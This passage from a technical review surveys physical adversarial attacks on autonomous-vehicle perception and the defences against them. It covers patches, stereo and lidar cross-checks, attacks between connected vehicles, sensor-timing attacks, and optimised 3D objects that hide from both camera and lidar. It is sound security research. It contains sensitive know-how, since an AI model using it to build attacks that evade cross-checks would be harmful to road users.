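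The attack relied on being close to the target. When Li and colleagues placed one cylinder at random, 7 to 27 m from the ego vehicle, the figure for BEVDet fell to 13%. With ten cylinders it rose to 74%, but these tests assumed that nothing blocked the view of the cylinders. The physical test consisted of example images in which a real object shifted a nearby car's box and caused the detector to report an extra car.

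The affected car has no pattern on it, so checking whether it looks suspicious from one side would not reveal the attack. A detector should still detect the car correctly using a camera that sees the car but not the cylinder. A camera at the roadside or in another lane might have such a view, because the car itself could block the cylinder.

### How much depth two cameras can measure

Suppose two parallel cameras are a distance $B$ apart. A point at distance $D$ and sideways position $X$ appears at different horizontal positions in the two images:

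$$x_1=\frac{fX}{D},\qquad x_2=\frac{f(X-B)}{D}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. The difference is called disparity:

$$d=x_1-x_2=\frac{fB}{D}$$

A nearby point therefore has a larger disparity than a distant one. To tell a solid object from a picture, the cameras have to measure its relief, the difference in depth between its nearest and furthest visible parts. For a relief of $r$, the difference in disparity is

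$$\Delta d=fB\left(\frac{1}{D}-\frac{1}{D+r}\right)\approx\frac{fBr}{D^2}$$

The signal falls with the square of the distance. The table uses a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a baseline of 0.5 m and a relief of 0.3 m, roughly the depth of a person's body.

| Distance | Disparity of the nearest part | Difference caused by relief |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 100 pixels | 5.7 pixels |
| 10 m | 50 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
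| 20 m | 25 pixels | 0.37 pixels |
| 40 m | 12.5 pixels | 0.09 pixels |

If the system could measure differences down to half a pixel, it could distinguish the person from a flat picture up to about 17 m away. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h, even without any reaction time. From 100 km/h it needs 64 m, and at that distance the relief causes a difference of only 0.04 pixels. Raising this to half a pixel would require increasing the product of focal length and baseline about 14 times. Averaging over many points reduces random errors, but not an error in the cameras' alignment.

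The gap between an object and its background is easier to measure than the object's relief. If a pedestrian stands 20 m away and 3 m in front of a wall, the disparity jumps by about 3.3 pixels at the edge of the body. A picture of a pedestrian on the wall produces no such jump. At 40 m the jump would still be about 0.9 pixels, ten times the difference caused by relief.

### When flatness is evidence of an attack

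Checking for flatness helps detect a creating attack that uses a realistic picture, such as a pedestrian on a poster. The label implies a solid body, but the depth measurement shows a flat surface. VOGUES, which looks for body parts, can't tell the poster from a real pedestrian.

When a patch is on a real object, its measured depth does not contradict its appearance. A stop sign is flat with or without stickers. A printed pattern that makes a detector miss a car follows the surface of the car's back, so the depth measurement still shows a car-shaped object at the right distance. For the monitor that Man and colleagues mounted on a pickup truck, the jump in depth at the truck's edge would also be real, so it would not expose the false label "person", but the shape and size of the surface could do so at close range.

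Depth can still help against a hiding attack if the system estimates it independently of the object detector. A large obstacle in the road with no matching detection should trigger caution, even if its class is unknown. This works for a car or a pedestrian but not for a stop sign, which has much the same depth profile as any other flat plate on a roadside post and can be identified only from the image.

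### Attacks on the depth estimate itself

Depth estimates from cameras use the same pixels that the attacker controls. *AdvMTO* (Cui, Tan et al., 2026) lists earlier physical attacks on single-camera and two-camera depth estimation, and an attack called BiTAA that targets object detection and depth estimation together. If a system gets both the label and the depth from one image, the two estimates therefore aren't independent, even if separate networks compute them.

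A single camera does not measure distance directly, so a network has to infer it from cues such as an object's size and position in the image. A surface pattern can alter this estimate, as in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*.

With two cameras, the attacker has to disturb the matching of points between the images. A repeating pattern shows how this could work. If a pattern on the back of a car repeats every $P$ metres, a program may match a stripe in one image with its neighbour in the other. In one direction, this mistake reduces the disparity by $fP/D$, and the estimated distance becomes

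$$D'=\frac{fB}{f(B-P)/D}=D\,\frac{B}{B-P}$$

With a baseline of 0.5 m and stripes that repeat every 0.1 m, the estimated distance is 25% too large, so a car 20 m away would seem to be 25 m away. The error stays at 25% as the ego vehicle approaches, so the estimate would not jump between frames.

The ego vehicle's speed could reveal this error. For each metre the ego vehicle drives towards a parked car, the estimated distance would fall by 1.25 m, so the parked car would seem to be approaching. A good matching program can also find the right stripe by using the car's edges, which don't repeat. This example is a geometrical argument and not a tested attack, but it shows that two camera views can be consistent with a wrong distance. Lidar measures distance without matching surface patterns.

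### Moving the camera to get another view

A robot or drone can move to get a wider baseline, though choosing where to move is harder than covering the distance. Moving 2 m sideways gives four times the baseline of the windscreen cameras in the example, as long as the object stays still between the two images.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, trained one network to recognise an object and another to choose the next camera movement. At step $t$, the recognition network combines the new image $o_t$ with a summary $b_{t-1}$ of the earlier ones, and the movement network then chooses an action $a_t$:

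$$(\hat{y}_t,\ b_t)=f(o_t,\ b_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t)$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted label. In theory, the best movement is the one that most reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. During training, Wu and colleagues covered part of each image with random noise instead of real adversarial patches, so that the networks would not just learn to recognise one kind of attack.

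The main tests used simulated 3D faces and up to four views. The table shows how often a patch made the system mistake one person for another. The viewpoint-robust patch was optimised to work within 15 degrees to either side.

| System | Three standard patches | Viewpoint-robust patch | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement, images combined | 4–8% | 77% | 77% |
| Random movement, recognition network with memory | 18–22% | 31% | 31% |
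| Learned movement | 3–7% | 11% | 16% |
| Learned movement, trained with noise patches | 3–5% | 7% | 8% |

Random movement alone stopped most patches that relied on a narrow range of angles. It did little against the patch optimised for changes of viewpoint, which succeeded in 89% or 98% of cases without a defence (two of the paper's tables give different figures). Extra views alone therefore protect poorly against an attacker who expects them. The memory and the choice of movement provided most of the protection in the last two rows.

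The adaptive attack succeeded more often, in 22.1% of cases, when the goal was to prevent recognition of a person. Wu and colleagues could only approximate the attack. Computing gradients through all the camera movements needed too much memory, so they optimised the patch over an average of possible movements.

Protection was weaker in a driving simulator. Patches on billboards lowered the detector's mean average precision from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2. The defence raised it to about 39, recovering between 41% and 55% of the loss. The paper's table for these tests includes no adaptive attack.

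Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, replaced the training method with reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error from rewards. The reward after each movement is

$$r_t=L(\hat{y}_{t-1},y)-\gamma\,L(\hat{y}_t,y)$$

where $L$ is the error in the predicted label, $y$ the correct label and $\gamma$ a factor that determines how much later results count. A movement earns a reward if it leads to a better prediction. This method works in simulators through which gradients can't pass, and it allowed Yang and colleagues to plan over 16 steps instead of four. They also trained the system on patches computed in advance against its image-processing network, instead of random noise.

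The adaptive tests on faces were also stronger, and included attacks that used gradients through the whole system and attacks that targeted recognition and movement separately. The most effective attack succeeded in 7.4% of cases when the goal was mistaken identity and 14.4% when it was to prevent recognition, compared with 9.4% and 22.1% for the original system.

The difference between ordinary and adaptive attacks was much larger for scanned 3D objects. Six attacks that did not account for the defence succeeded in 2.3% to 4.3% of cases, while an adaptive attack succeeded in 29%. The strongest of the other defences tested did worse, with the adaptive attack succeeding in 45% of cases.

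Yang and colleagues attached patches to the sides of vehicles in simulated driving scenes. The patches reduced average precision from 81% to between 28% and 39% without the defence, but it stayed at 82% or above with the new system. The table again includes no adaptive attack, and the 29% success rate on 3D objects is a reason not to assume that the defence would withstand one in driving scenes.

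All these tests were run in simulation, where moving the camera is easy. A security gate could prompt a person to turn their head, and a drone could fly around an object, but a car on a busy road can't circle another vehicle before deciding whether to brake. The method also combines the views into a single prediction and raises no alarm when they disagree, so it may produce the correct label without alerting the operator to an attempted attack.

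### Views from other vehicles

Cars that exchange data can get a wide range of viewing angles without extra movement. A vehicle in the next lane may have a clear view of the unpatched side of a car, or of a pedestrian behind a parked van. Sending full camera images takes a lot of bandwidth, so many systems instead exchange feature maps, the intermediate results of a neural network. The receiving vehicle merges these with its own feature map before it detects objects.

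Messages between vehicles create a new way to attack. According to *GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), authentication can confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it gives no protection if an attacker controls a legitimate vehicle with valid credentials. Such an attacker also knows the model in detail, because vehicles need the same one to exchange feature maps.

An obvious defence is for the ego vehicle (the victim) to compare the combined result with what it detects alone. Tao and colleagues designed an attack to evade this comparison. The malicious vehicle requests the victim's feature map and runs the detector on it, with and without the attacker's data, to find where the victim's view is poor. It then concentrates small changes in those areas, where the victim can't tell a false object from a real one that only the other vehicle could detect.

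A report of a hidden pedestrian is most useful when the ego vehicle has no evidence of its own, so rejecting every report that differs from what the vehicle sees would remove the benefit of sharing. Tao and colleagues' defence therefore gives less weight to disagreement where the ego vehicle's confidence is low, and checks how the reported scene changes over time in those areas. In simulated tests, they report up to 34.69% better average precision than earlier defences under the new attack, and 5–8% under other attacks. The check over time works best when the attacker alternates between honest and false messages, because the honest ones provide a reference.

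## What can lidar or radar show when a patch fools the camera?

Lidar and radar measure quantities that ink hardly changes, whereas a second camera records the same printed colours as the first. Both sensors are on the ego vehicle, so they don't rely on messages from other vehicles, which may be false. A patch can make a camera-based detector miss the car ahead, but the car still reflects laser pulses and radio waves from the same place.

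### What ink leaves unchanged

Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse:

$$D=\frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ the time until the reflection returns, about 133 nanoseconds for an object 20 m away. A paper poster brings the surface forward by about a tenth of a millimetre, far less than the lidar's own error. Ink can change how much of the pulse the surface reflects, so a very dark pattern may return too little light at long range, but the travel time stays the same.

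Radar measures relative speed through the Doppler effect. If an object approaches at speed $v$, the frequency of the reflected wave rises by

$$\Delta f=\frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, about 3.9 mm for a common type of car radar. An approach at 10 m/s raises the frequency by about 5,100 Hz, whatever is printed on the object.

Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues note in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* that lidar lacks texture information, radar data are sparse, and cameras are sensitive to changes in lighting. Lidar is therefore most useful for detecting an object and measuring its position and size. Size was the most useful evidence in PhySense, which estimated it from the image that contained the patch. Lidar can measure size without that image. An attacker who can change an object's shape as well as its colours may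 deceive both the camera and the lidar.

### How to compare lidar points with camera detections

A basic camera–lidar cross-check has five steps:

1. **Calibration.** Engineers measure the rotation $R$ and the offset $T$ between the two sensors. They also measure the camera's focal length and image centre, which form a matrix $K$.
2. **Time alignment.** The system pairs each image with the lidar scan closest to it in time and corrects for the vehicle's movement between the two.
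3. **Clustering.** A program removes the points on the road surface and groups the rest into clusters, each of which should belong to one object.
4. **Projection.** The program computes where each lidar point $X$ would appear in the image and draws a box around each cluster.
5. **Matching.** The program pairs these boxes with the detector's boxes, for example by their IoU, and examines the boxes without a partner and the pairs that contradict each other.

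The projection in the fourth step is

$$z\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}=K\,(RX+T)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the pixel coordinates and $z$ is the point's distance along the camera's axis. The table shows how a system could interpret the result.

| Lidar | Camera detector | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | No box | Hiding attack | Ordinary missed detection, glare, or an object outside the detector's classes |
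| No cluster, or only a flat surface | Box | Creating attack | Object too far away for lidar, or behind something that blocks the laser |
| Cluster with the wrong size or speed for the label | Box | Misclassification attack | Two objects merged into one cluster, or one object partly blocked |
| Cluster beside the box | Box | Attack that shifts the box, such as tracker hijacking | Poor calibration or time alignment |

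An attack that creates a false object rarely leaves the lidar with no points in the detection box. If stickers on a wall make the detector report a stop sign, the laser still hits the wall. The points inside the box are evidence against the sign because they belong to a larger flat surface, with no separate plate or post. If a projector casts a pedestrian onto the road, the third step removes the points inside the box because they belong to the road surface, leaving no cluster to match the box.

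Small errors in the first two steps can look like attacks. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is misaligned by half a degree, every projected point shifts by about 9 pixels. At 50 m, a car 1.8 m wide covers 36 pixels, so its two boxes still overlap with an IoU of about 0.6. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide covers 10 pixels, and the IoU falls to 0.07. The check would then report both a hidden pedestrian and an invented one. A timing error of 0.1 seconds shifts the points by 35 pixels when the vehicle is turning at 20 degrees per second.

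### Why the sensors disagree without an attack

Lidar has few points on distant objects. If neighbouring laser beams are $\alpha$ apart horizontally and $\beta$ apart vertically, in radians, an object of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $D$ reflects roughly

$$N\approx\frac{wh}{\alpha\beta D^2}$$

points. With spacings of 0.2 and 0.4 degrees, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide reflects about 87 points at 20 m, 14 at 50 m and three or four at 100 m. Three points are too few to confirm a pedestrian, and their absence is weak evidence that the camera is wrong.

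The sensors also have different positions on the vehicle, so a lidar on the roof may detect a person behind a parked car whom the windscreen camera can't see. Weather and damage can further change what each sensor detects. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, modelled 16 kinds of camera fault, seven from damage to the camera and nine from its surroundings. A bumpy road can turn the camera or shift the lidar's mount, raindrops on the lens scatter light and cover part of the view, and a strong light such as another car's high beam can overload the lidar's receiver. These faults can also be dangerous in themselves. When Tian and colleagues injected them into simulations of the Apollo driving system, they found safety violations, and they reproduced more than 60% of these with a real vehicle.

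The most frequent cause of mismatches may be the detector. In the road test by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v2 missed an ordinary stop sign in most frames beyond 15 m. Even a detector that misses 5% of visible objects would produce an average of one mismatch per frame on a street with 20 objects.

A designer can reduce false alarms by ignoring objects outside the vehicle's path and by requiring the mismatch to persist. But waiting for three lidar scans at ten scans per second takes 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 m. Ignoring objects outside the path also delays the response to a pedestrian who is about to step into it.

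### What PhyScout checks

*Seeing is Not Always Believing* (Liu and Park, 2021) addresses how to detect attacks that cause perception errors in autonomous vehicles. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) covers false positions of the ego vehicle as well as hidden, invented and mislabelled objects. It compares the vehicle's estimated position and object list with geometry computed from successive camera images. It can check objects reported by a lidar, but it does not use lidar points to do so.

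PhyScout first finds keypoints, which are small, distinctive details such as corners. It matches the same keypoint in images from different positions and computes its place in 3D by triangulation. It then predicts where the point should appear in the next image. If $k_i$ is the keypoint's actual position and $m_i$ the predicted one, the average error over $n$ points is

$$e=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|k_i-m_i\|$$

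This is a simplified form of the weighted error that PhyScout minimises. The meaning of $e$ depends on the kind of attack:

- For an invented object, PhyScout assigns the object's reported distance to the keypoints inside its box. An error above 10 raises an alarm because the points do not move as they would at that distance.
- For a hidden object, it predicts where the last known box should now be. If the detector reports no box but the keypoints are still there, with an error below 10, PhyScout raises an alarm.
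- For a mislabelled object, it raises an alarm if the class changes while the error stays below 10, since the object itself has not changed.

Like AdvIT and ADAV, the last two rules need a correct detection first, so they miss an attack that already works when the object comes into view. The rule for invented objects can also miss a false stop sign produced by stickers on a wall, because the keypoints move exactly as predicted if the system assigns the sign the wall's true distance.

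In the main tests, Xu and colleagues ran the Apollo driving system with the Carla simulator and changed Apollo's internal messages to insert a false obstacle, move a real one out of view and relabel a car as a bird. PhyScout detected each of these attacks in 55 to 75 milliseconds without a graphics card, while Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn the false data into a control command. But the attacks were perfectly steady and changed no pixels, so the tests do not show how a real patch affects the keypoints.

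One indoor test did use printed patches. A small vehicle started 5 m from a stop sign and drove towards it at 1 m/s. PhyScout detected the adversarial signs at all three angles tested and raised no false alarms on ordinary signs. The paper gives the number of trials as twenty in one place and ten in another. Either number is small, and the test was slower and had fewer moving objects than driving on a street.

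Xu and colleagues also optimised patches to increase the error. Patches of up to 96 by 96 pixels raised the average error to between 3.4 and 4.7, which had little effect on PhyScout. The researchers placed each patch at random and measured the error over the whole image, where a small patch covers few keypoints. An attacker would place the patch on the object to be hidden, where it could cover most of the keypoints in the predicted box. The tests did not measure how hard it is to raise the error above 10 there, which would suppress the alarm for a hidden object.

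### Why sensor fusion is not a cross-check

Many vehicles already combine camera and lidar data, but this does not make them compare the two. In a typical fusion model, one network $E_C$ extracts features from the image $x_C$ and another, $E_L$, extracts features from the lidar points $x_L$. A function $F$ merges them, and a final network $g$ produces the detections:

$$y=g\big(F(E_C(x_C),\ E_L(x_L))\big)$$

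With only one output, $y$, there is nothing to compare. The attacker can also compute how each image pixel affects $y$ and use this to optimise a patch, without changing any lidar points.

A simplified calculation shows how the camera can outweigh an intact lidar. Suppose the model adds up evidence for an object and converts the total $z$ into a confidence:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The lidar contributes $+3$, the camera $+1$ and a fixed term $-2$, for a total of 2 and a confidence of 88%. Removing the camera's contribution would lower the confidence only to 73%. But if a patch changes the camera's contribution to $-4$, the total becomes $-3$ and the confidence falls to 5%, even though the lidar still contributes $+3$.

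*Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) demonstrated such attacks on six camera–lidar fusion models and one camera-only model. The attack first computes a heatmap of how sensitive the detections are to changes in each part of the image, then uses a strategy suited to the model. On average, the patches lowered the models' mean average precision from 0.824 to 0.353. Patches meant to hide one particular object lowered its detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. Most of the experiments were digital or simulated. The physical ones used a camera on a tripod on a closed road, so they do not show how a moving vehicle would respond.

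*Fusion is Not Enough* describes the camera as the less significant of the two sensors, and the camera's influence can seem small in tests. When Shahriar and colleagues gave the fusion model MVXNet current lidar data but camera images up to five frames old, its average precision for cars stayed at about 84 out of 100. However, an old image of a street still produces ordinary features, whereas a patch can produce extreme ones, so tests with delayed, missing or noisy images are a poor guide to how a fusion model will respond to an optimised patch.

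According to Tian and colleagues, production systems such as Apollo process camera and lidar data with separate models and then combine the results. A cross-check can compare the two models' outputs, but only before the system combines them.

### Signs, lane markings and traffic lights

Distance and shape cannot settle every disagreement. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that only a camera can read traffic signs, identify lane markings and see the colour of a traffic light. Lidar, like a pair of cameras used to measure depth, detects any road sign only as a flat plate on a post.

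The outline of the plate could help, since a stop sign is octagonal. But with the beam spacing used above, a stop sign 0.75 m across reflects about 48 points at 20 m and eight at 50 m, which is too few to distinguish an octagon from a circle. If a patch hides the sign from the camera's detector, the lidar may still find a plate with no matching camera box. But roads also have many advertisements and street-name signs, so an alarm for every such plate would be useless.

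Lidar can sometimes help check lane markings, because road paint often reflects more of its light than asphalt does. However, an attacker can change the surface, and worn or wet paint weakens this evidence. Xu and colleagues include false lane markings among the attacks PhyScout should detect, but their simulated tests do not cover them. Traffic lights are harder still to check, because a red light has the same shape, distance and speed as a green one.

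A stored map can provide a second estimate for permanent signs and lanes. If the map includes a stop sign at a junction and the camera detects none, the vehicle can slow down. The map can't confirm a temporary sign that workers put up that morning. It can show that a junction has a traffic light but not the light's current colour, for which the vehicle would need another camera or a radio message from the signal.

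### How independent are two models of the same image?

When only the camera has the necessary information, a vehicle can still compare two models that process its images. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit compare an object detector with an instance segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels of each object. Two detections agree if their boxes overlap with an IoU above a set level, such as 50%, and they have the same label. If the models find $N_{\text{det}}$ and $N_{\text{seg}}$ objects, of which $M$ agree, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

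$$C=\frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}}+C_{\text{seg}}},\qquad C_{\text{det}}=\frac{M}{N_{\text{det}}},\quad C_{\text{seg}}=\frac{M}{N_{\text{seg}}}$$

A low score raises an alarm. In the digital tests, Chen and colleagues slightly changed every pixel in 1,000 driving images and compared 30 pairs of models. Every pair reached an AUC above 85%, and the best reached 99.9%.

A score for the whole image suits these attacks because they disrupted many objects at once, but a patch usually targets only one. Suppose both models find the same ten objects and a patch hides one from the detector alone. The detector's nine remaining boxes all agree with the segmentation model, so $C$ falls only from 1 to 0.95. Unattacked images averaged 0.91 for one pair of models, so this drop would not stand out from ordinary disagreement. Comparing each object separately would be more sensitive,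 but it would also react to every ordinary missed detection.

The two models are also far from independent. Chen and colleagues attacked a detector built on ResNet-50, a network that extracts image features. The table shows how the attack affected that detector and two segmentation models they had not optimised it for.

| Model | Feature network | Precision without attack | Precision under attack |
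|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked detector | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 |
| Segmentation model | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Segmentation model | Swin transformer | 21.0 | 9.4 |

The model with the same kind of feature network lost almost all its precision, although its task was different. Chen and colleagues still recommend pairing such similar models, because when both fail, they detect different nonexistent objects in different places, so their outputs differ greatly. This advice may not apply to a patch that hides a single sign, because if the attack transfers to the second model, both miss the sign and their outputs match. Models with different feature networks would then be a better choice, even though their outputs differ more often without an attack.

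The adaptive attack added a term that rewards agreement between the models:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\beta L_{\text{con}}+(1-\beta)(L_{\text{det}}+L_{\text{seg}})$$

where $L_{\text{det}}$ and $L_{\text{seg}}$ measure the errors of the two models, $L_{\text{con}}$ the similarity of their outputs, and $\beta$ how much weight the similarity has. Attacking both models without this term gave an average consistency score of 0.34, and including it raised the score to 0.52. Both models still failed almost completely, with precisions of 1.2 and 2.7. The AUC was still 0.95 with $\beta=0.995$. But the reported precisions match a pair with different feature networks, so this test does not show whether the recommended pairs would withstand the same attack.

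Chen and colleagues also drove a test vehicle towards a printed adversarial stop sign from 50 m away. At 25 m and 20 m, the detector missed the sign but the segmentation model found it, and the check raised an alarm. The vehicle's computer logged the alarm but did not pass it to the driving system. The attackers had optimised the sign against the detector alone, so the test does not cover a patch made to deceive both models.

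### What happens if the clocks are wrong

Comparing sensors also requires knowing when each measurement was taken. Shahriar and colleagues describe an attack called DejaVu, which delays one sensor's data without changing the content. The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, for example through the diagnostic port, a remote software flaw or tampering during manufacture. The attacker can then disturb the shared clock, falsify timestamps or resend old data under the identity of a real sensor.

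A delay of one lidar frame, about 0.1 seconds, lowered MVXNet's average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7. Some of this loss probably comes from boxes in slightly outdated positions, since a vehicle at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in that time. A tracking model depended more on the camera, and its tracking score fell from 82.1 to 22.1 when the images were three frames late. In simulations with the driving software Autoware, the attack caused collisions and unnecessary braking.

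A delay between camera and lidar data can make a cross-check find mismatches where there is no patch. Allowing larger differences to compensate makes real attacks easier to miss. Shahriar and colleagues also argue that neither PercepGuard nor PhyScout would detect a small delay, because neither checks whether the timestamps are correct.

In a follow-up paper, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, present a defence called AION, which infers the timing from the content of the data. A neural network converts each image and each lidar scan into a list of 256 numbers. It learns to produce similar lists for data from the same moment and increasingly different ones for data further apart in time. For an image with list $r_C^{(i)}$ and a scan with list $r_L^{(j)}$, the similarity is

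$$S_{ij}=\frac{r_C^{(i)}\cdot r_L^{(j)}}{\|r_C^{(i)}\|\,\|r_L^{(j)}\|}$$

AION compares a few recent images with a few recent scans and looks for the sequence of pairs with the highest total similarity. This method, dynamic time warping, allows one stream to run ahead of or behind the other. Normally, the best sequence matches each image with the scan from the same moment. A delay in one stream produces a different sequence or a lower total, either of which raises the anomaly score.

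When the attacker delayed or reordered only one sensor's data, AION's average AUC was about 0.95. AION added 3.3 milliseconds of computing time per frame. The tests covered only timing attacks, so they do not show how a patch would affect the comparison.

AION failed when the attacker delayed both sensors by the same amount. Its AUC fell to 0.13 on one dataset and 0.10 on the other, far below the 0.5 of a random guess. The attacked data usually looked more consistent than normal data because the camera and lidar showed the same out-of-date scene. Shahriar and colleagues suggest adding data from the vehicle's motion sensors. An independent motion sensor would register a turn before it appeared in the delayed images or lidar scans.

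## Can one attack fool the camera and another sensor together?

A cross-check between two sensors fails if one object misleads both in the same way. A flat printed patch seldom does this, because the lidar still measures the right distance. *Fusion is Not Enough* showed that such a patch can defeat a fusion model, but a cross-check keeps the lidar's estimate separate from the camera's. To get past a cross-check, attackers have changed an object's shape, which affects both camera images and lidar points. Others have used surfaces that look unusual in both ordinary and thermal images, or injected false lidar points that agree with an unaltered camera image.

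For a hiding attack, let $c_1(s)$ and $c_2(s)$ be the confidence with which each sensor's detector reports an object whose shape and surface are $s$. The attack has to achieve

$$\max\big(c_1(s),\ c_2(s)\big)<\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest confidence at which the detectors report an object. If only one confidence falls below $\tau$, the detectors disagree and the cross-check can raise an alarm. If both do, the detectors agree that nothing is there.

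### One shape that hides an object from camera and lidar

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) challenged the assumption that an attacker can't deceive every sensor at once. Engineers have often treated sensor fusion as a general defence on the basis of that assumption. In the paper's attack, the attacker places an object such as a slightly misshapen traffic cone in the road so that a self-driving car fails to detect it and drives into it.

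The optimisation starts from a 3D model of an ordinary cone. A program adds the cone to a camera image and a lidar scan of the same road, and computes how moving each point on the cone's surface slightly would change both detectors' outputs. It then moves the points slightly and repeats. Both sets of sensor data come from the same shape, so they stay physically consistent. The attacker needs full knowledge of both detectors, as well as camera and lidar recordings from the road chosen for the attack.

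Cao and colleagues tested four pairings of camera and lidar models from Apollo and Autoware. Both systems combine the two models' outputs with fixed rules. An attack counted as successful only if both models missed the object, so no rule for combining the outputs could have recovered it.

| Object | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone or bench, 7 m ahead | Added digitally to 100 driving scenes | Both models missed it in every scene |
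| Child's toy car, 7 m ahead | Added digitally to 100 driving scenes | Both models missed it in 91–97% of scenes |
| Traffic cone, 5–35 m ahead | Added digitally at varying positions | Both models missed it in about 96% of cases |
| Traffic cone | Apollo driving at 30 km/h in a simulator | Collision in all 100 runs |
| Miniature traffic cone | Real camera and lidar in a laboratory | Both models missed it at 18 of 20 positions |

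The changes in shape were small, moving each point on the surface by about 3.4 cm on average. Random dents of a similar size hid the cone from both models in only 8% of scenes, so optimising the shape matters far more than simply denting it. In the simulator, the models missed the cone in every frame, so a consistency check over time had no earlier detection to compare against. The car always stopped for an ordinary cone.

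The physical evidence is weaker. In a full-size road test without a camera, a lidar model missed an adversarial cube in 107 of 108 frames but found an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99. The test of both sensors together used a cone and road at less than a sixth of their real size, with the cone at distances equivalent to 3–3.5 m in front of a full-size car. By the paper's estimate, a car travelling at 25 mph needs about 7 m to brake, so it would have to detect the cone from farther away than the distances tested.

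A simpler lidar check that clusters points might also find the cone. Both lidar models in the tests were neural networks, which can fail to recognise an object even when they receive plenty of points from it. A cone 1 m tall and 0.5 m wide reflects about 200 points at 7 m if the lidar beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees vertically. Moving the cone's surface by a few centimetres would not remove these points, so clustering them should still reveal an obstacle in the lane, and the car could brake without knowing that it is a cone. The tests do not show whether an optimised shape could escape this check.

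### Adding radar

*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to systems that combine camera, lidar and radar. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), the attack uses an object whose colours affect the camera and whose surface properties disturb the reflection of laser light and radio waves. Zhu and colleagues report that two small objects of this kind continuously hid a target vehicle from the victim's perception system on a real vehicle testbed.

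This is stronger physical evidence than the miniature cone because it involves a real vehicle and a third sensor. But an attack that hides a vehicle from the combined output may not hide it from every sensor individually. To detect the attack, a cross-check would need only one sensor's separate estimate to remain correct.

### A textured object on a car's roof

The cone attack relied on shape. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) optimised both the shape and the colours of an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the car below it. They wanted one object to work on every car in every scene of a dataset. The attacker had full knowledge of the target model, MMF, which processes camera images and lidar points in separate branches, projects the image features into 3D and merges them with the lidar features.

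The main part of the loss is

$$L_{\text{hide}}=-\sum_b \mathrm{IoU}(b,b^*)\,\log\big(1-\text{score}(b)\big)$$

where $b^*$ is the car's true box and the sum covers the model's candidate boxes $b$. The loss falls as the model loses confidence in boxes that overlap the car. Two further terms reward false detections elsewhere and keep the object's surface smooth.

Tu and colleagues also optimised the object against one branch at a time to see which branch caused the errors. The object's shape and colours still appeared in both sensors' data. The table shows the share of previously detected cars that the model then missed. XENITH, like KITTI, is a dataset of real driving.

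| Object on the roof | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|
| Random shape and colours | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| Optimised against the lidar branch | 8.0% | 9.5% |
| Optimised against the image branch | 26.1% | 42.8% |
| Optimised against both branches | 32.8% | 43.2% |

Most of the damage came through the image branch. A lidar-only detector missed 31.9% of cars on KITTI and 23.8% on XENITH when the object was designed to fool it, so adding the camera protected the model from attacks on lidar but gave the attacker an easier input to attack. On XENITH, the fused model was more vulnerable than the lidar-only one.

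The image branch also caused false detections far behind the car. The edge of the rooftop object may be only a few pixels from a distant building in the image. If the model assigns the object's image features to lidar points on the building, it can report a vehicle there. Small timing differences between the sensors make this mistake more likely, because the lidar scans continuously while the camera captures a single moment.

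Training on adversarial objects and adding a noise-suppressing step to the image network reduced missed cars on XENITH from 43.2% to 3.6%. The share of attacks that created false detections fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%. Tu and colleagues caution that this training may not protect against other kinds of attack.

All these tests were simulations, and the object could be as large as 1.6 m by 1.6 m by 1 m. A car counted as missed if no predicted box overlapped the true one with an IoU above 0.7, so some missed cars may still have had a slightly misplaced box that a car behind might brake for. The attack targeted one merged output, so the results do not show how often separate camera and lidar detectors would miss the same car.

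### False lidar points that agree with the camera

An attacker can make a camera and another sensor falsely agree without interfering with the camera. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who uses a laser device to insert up to 200 false points into a vehicle's lidar data. The attacker doesn't know the perception model and needs only the approximate position of a real car in the scene.

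The attack exploits the camera's inability to measure distance directly. All points on one line of sight have the same position $(u,v)$ in the image:

$$X(z)=z\,K^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

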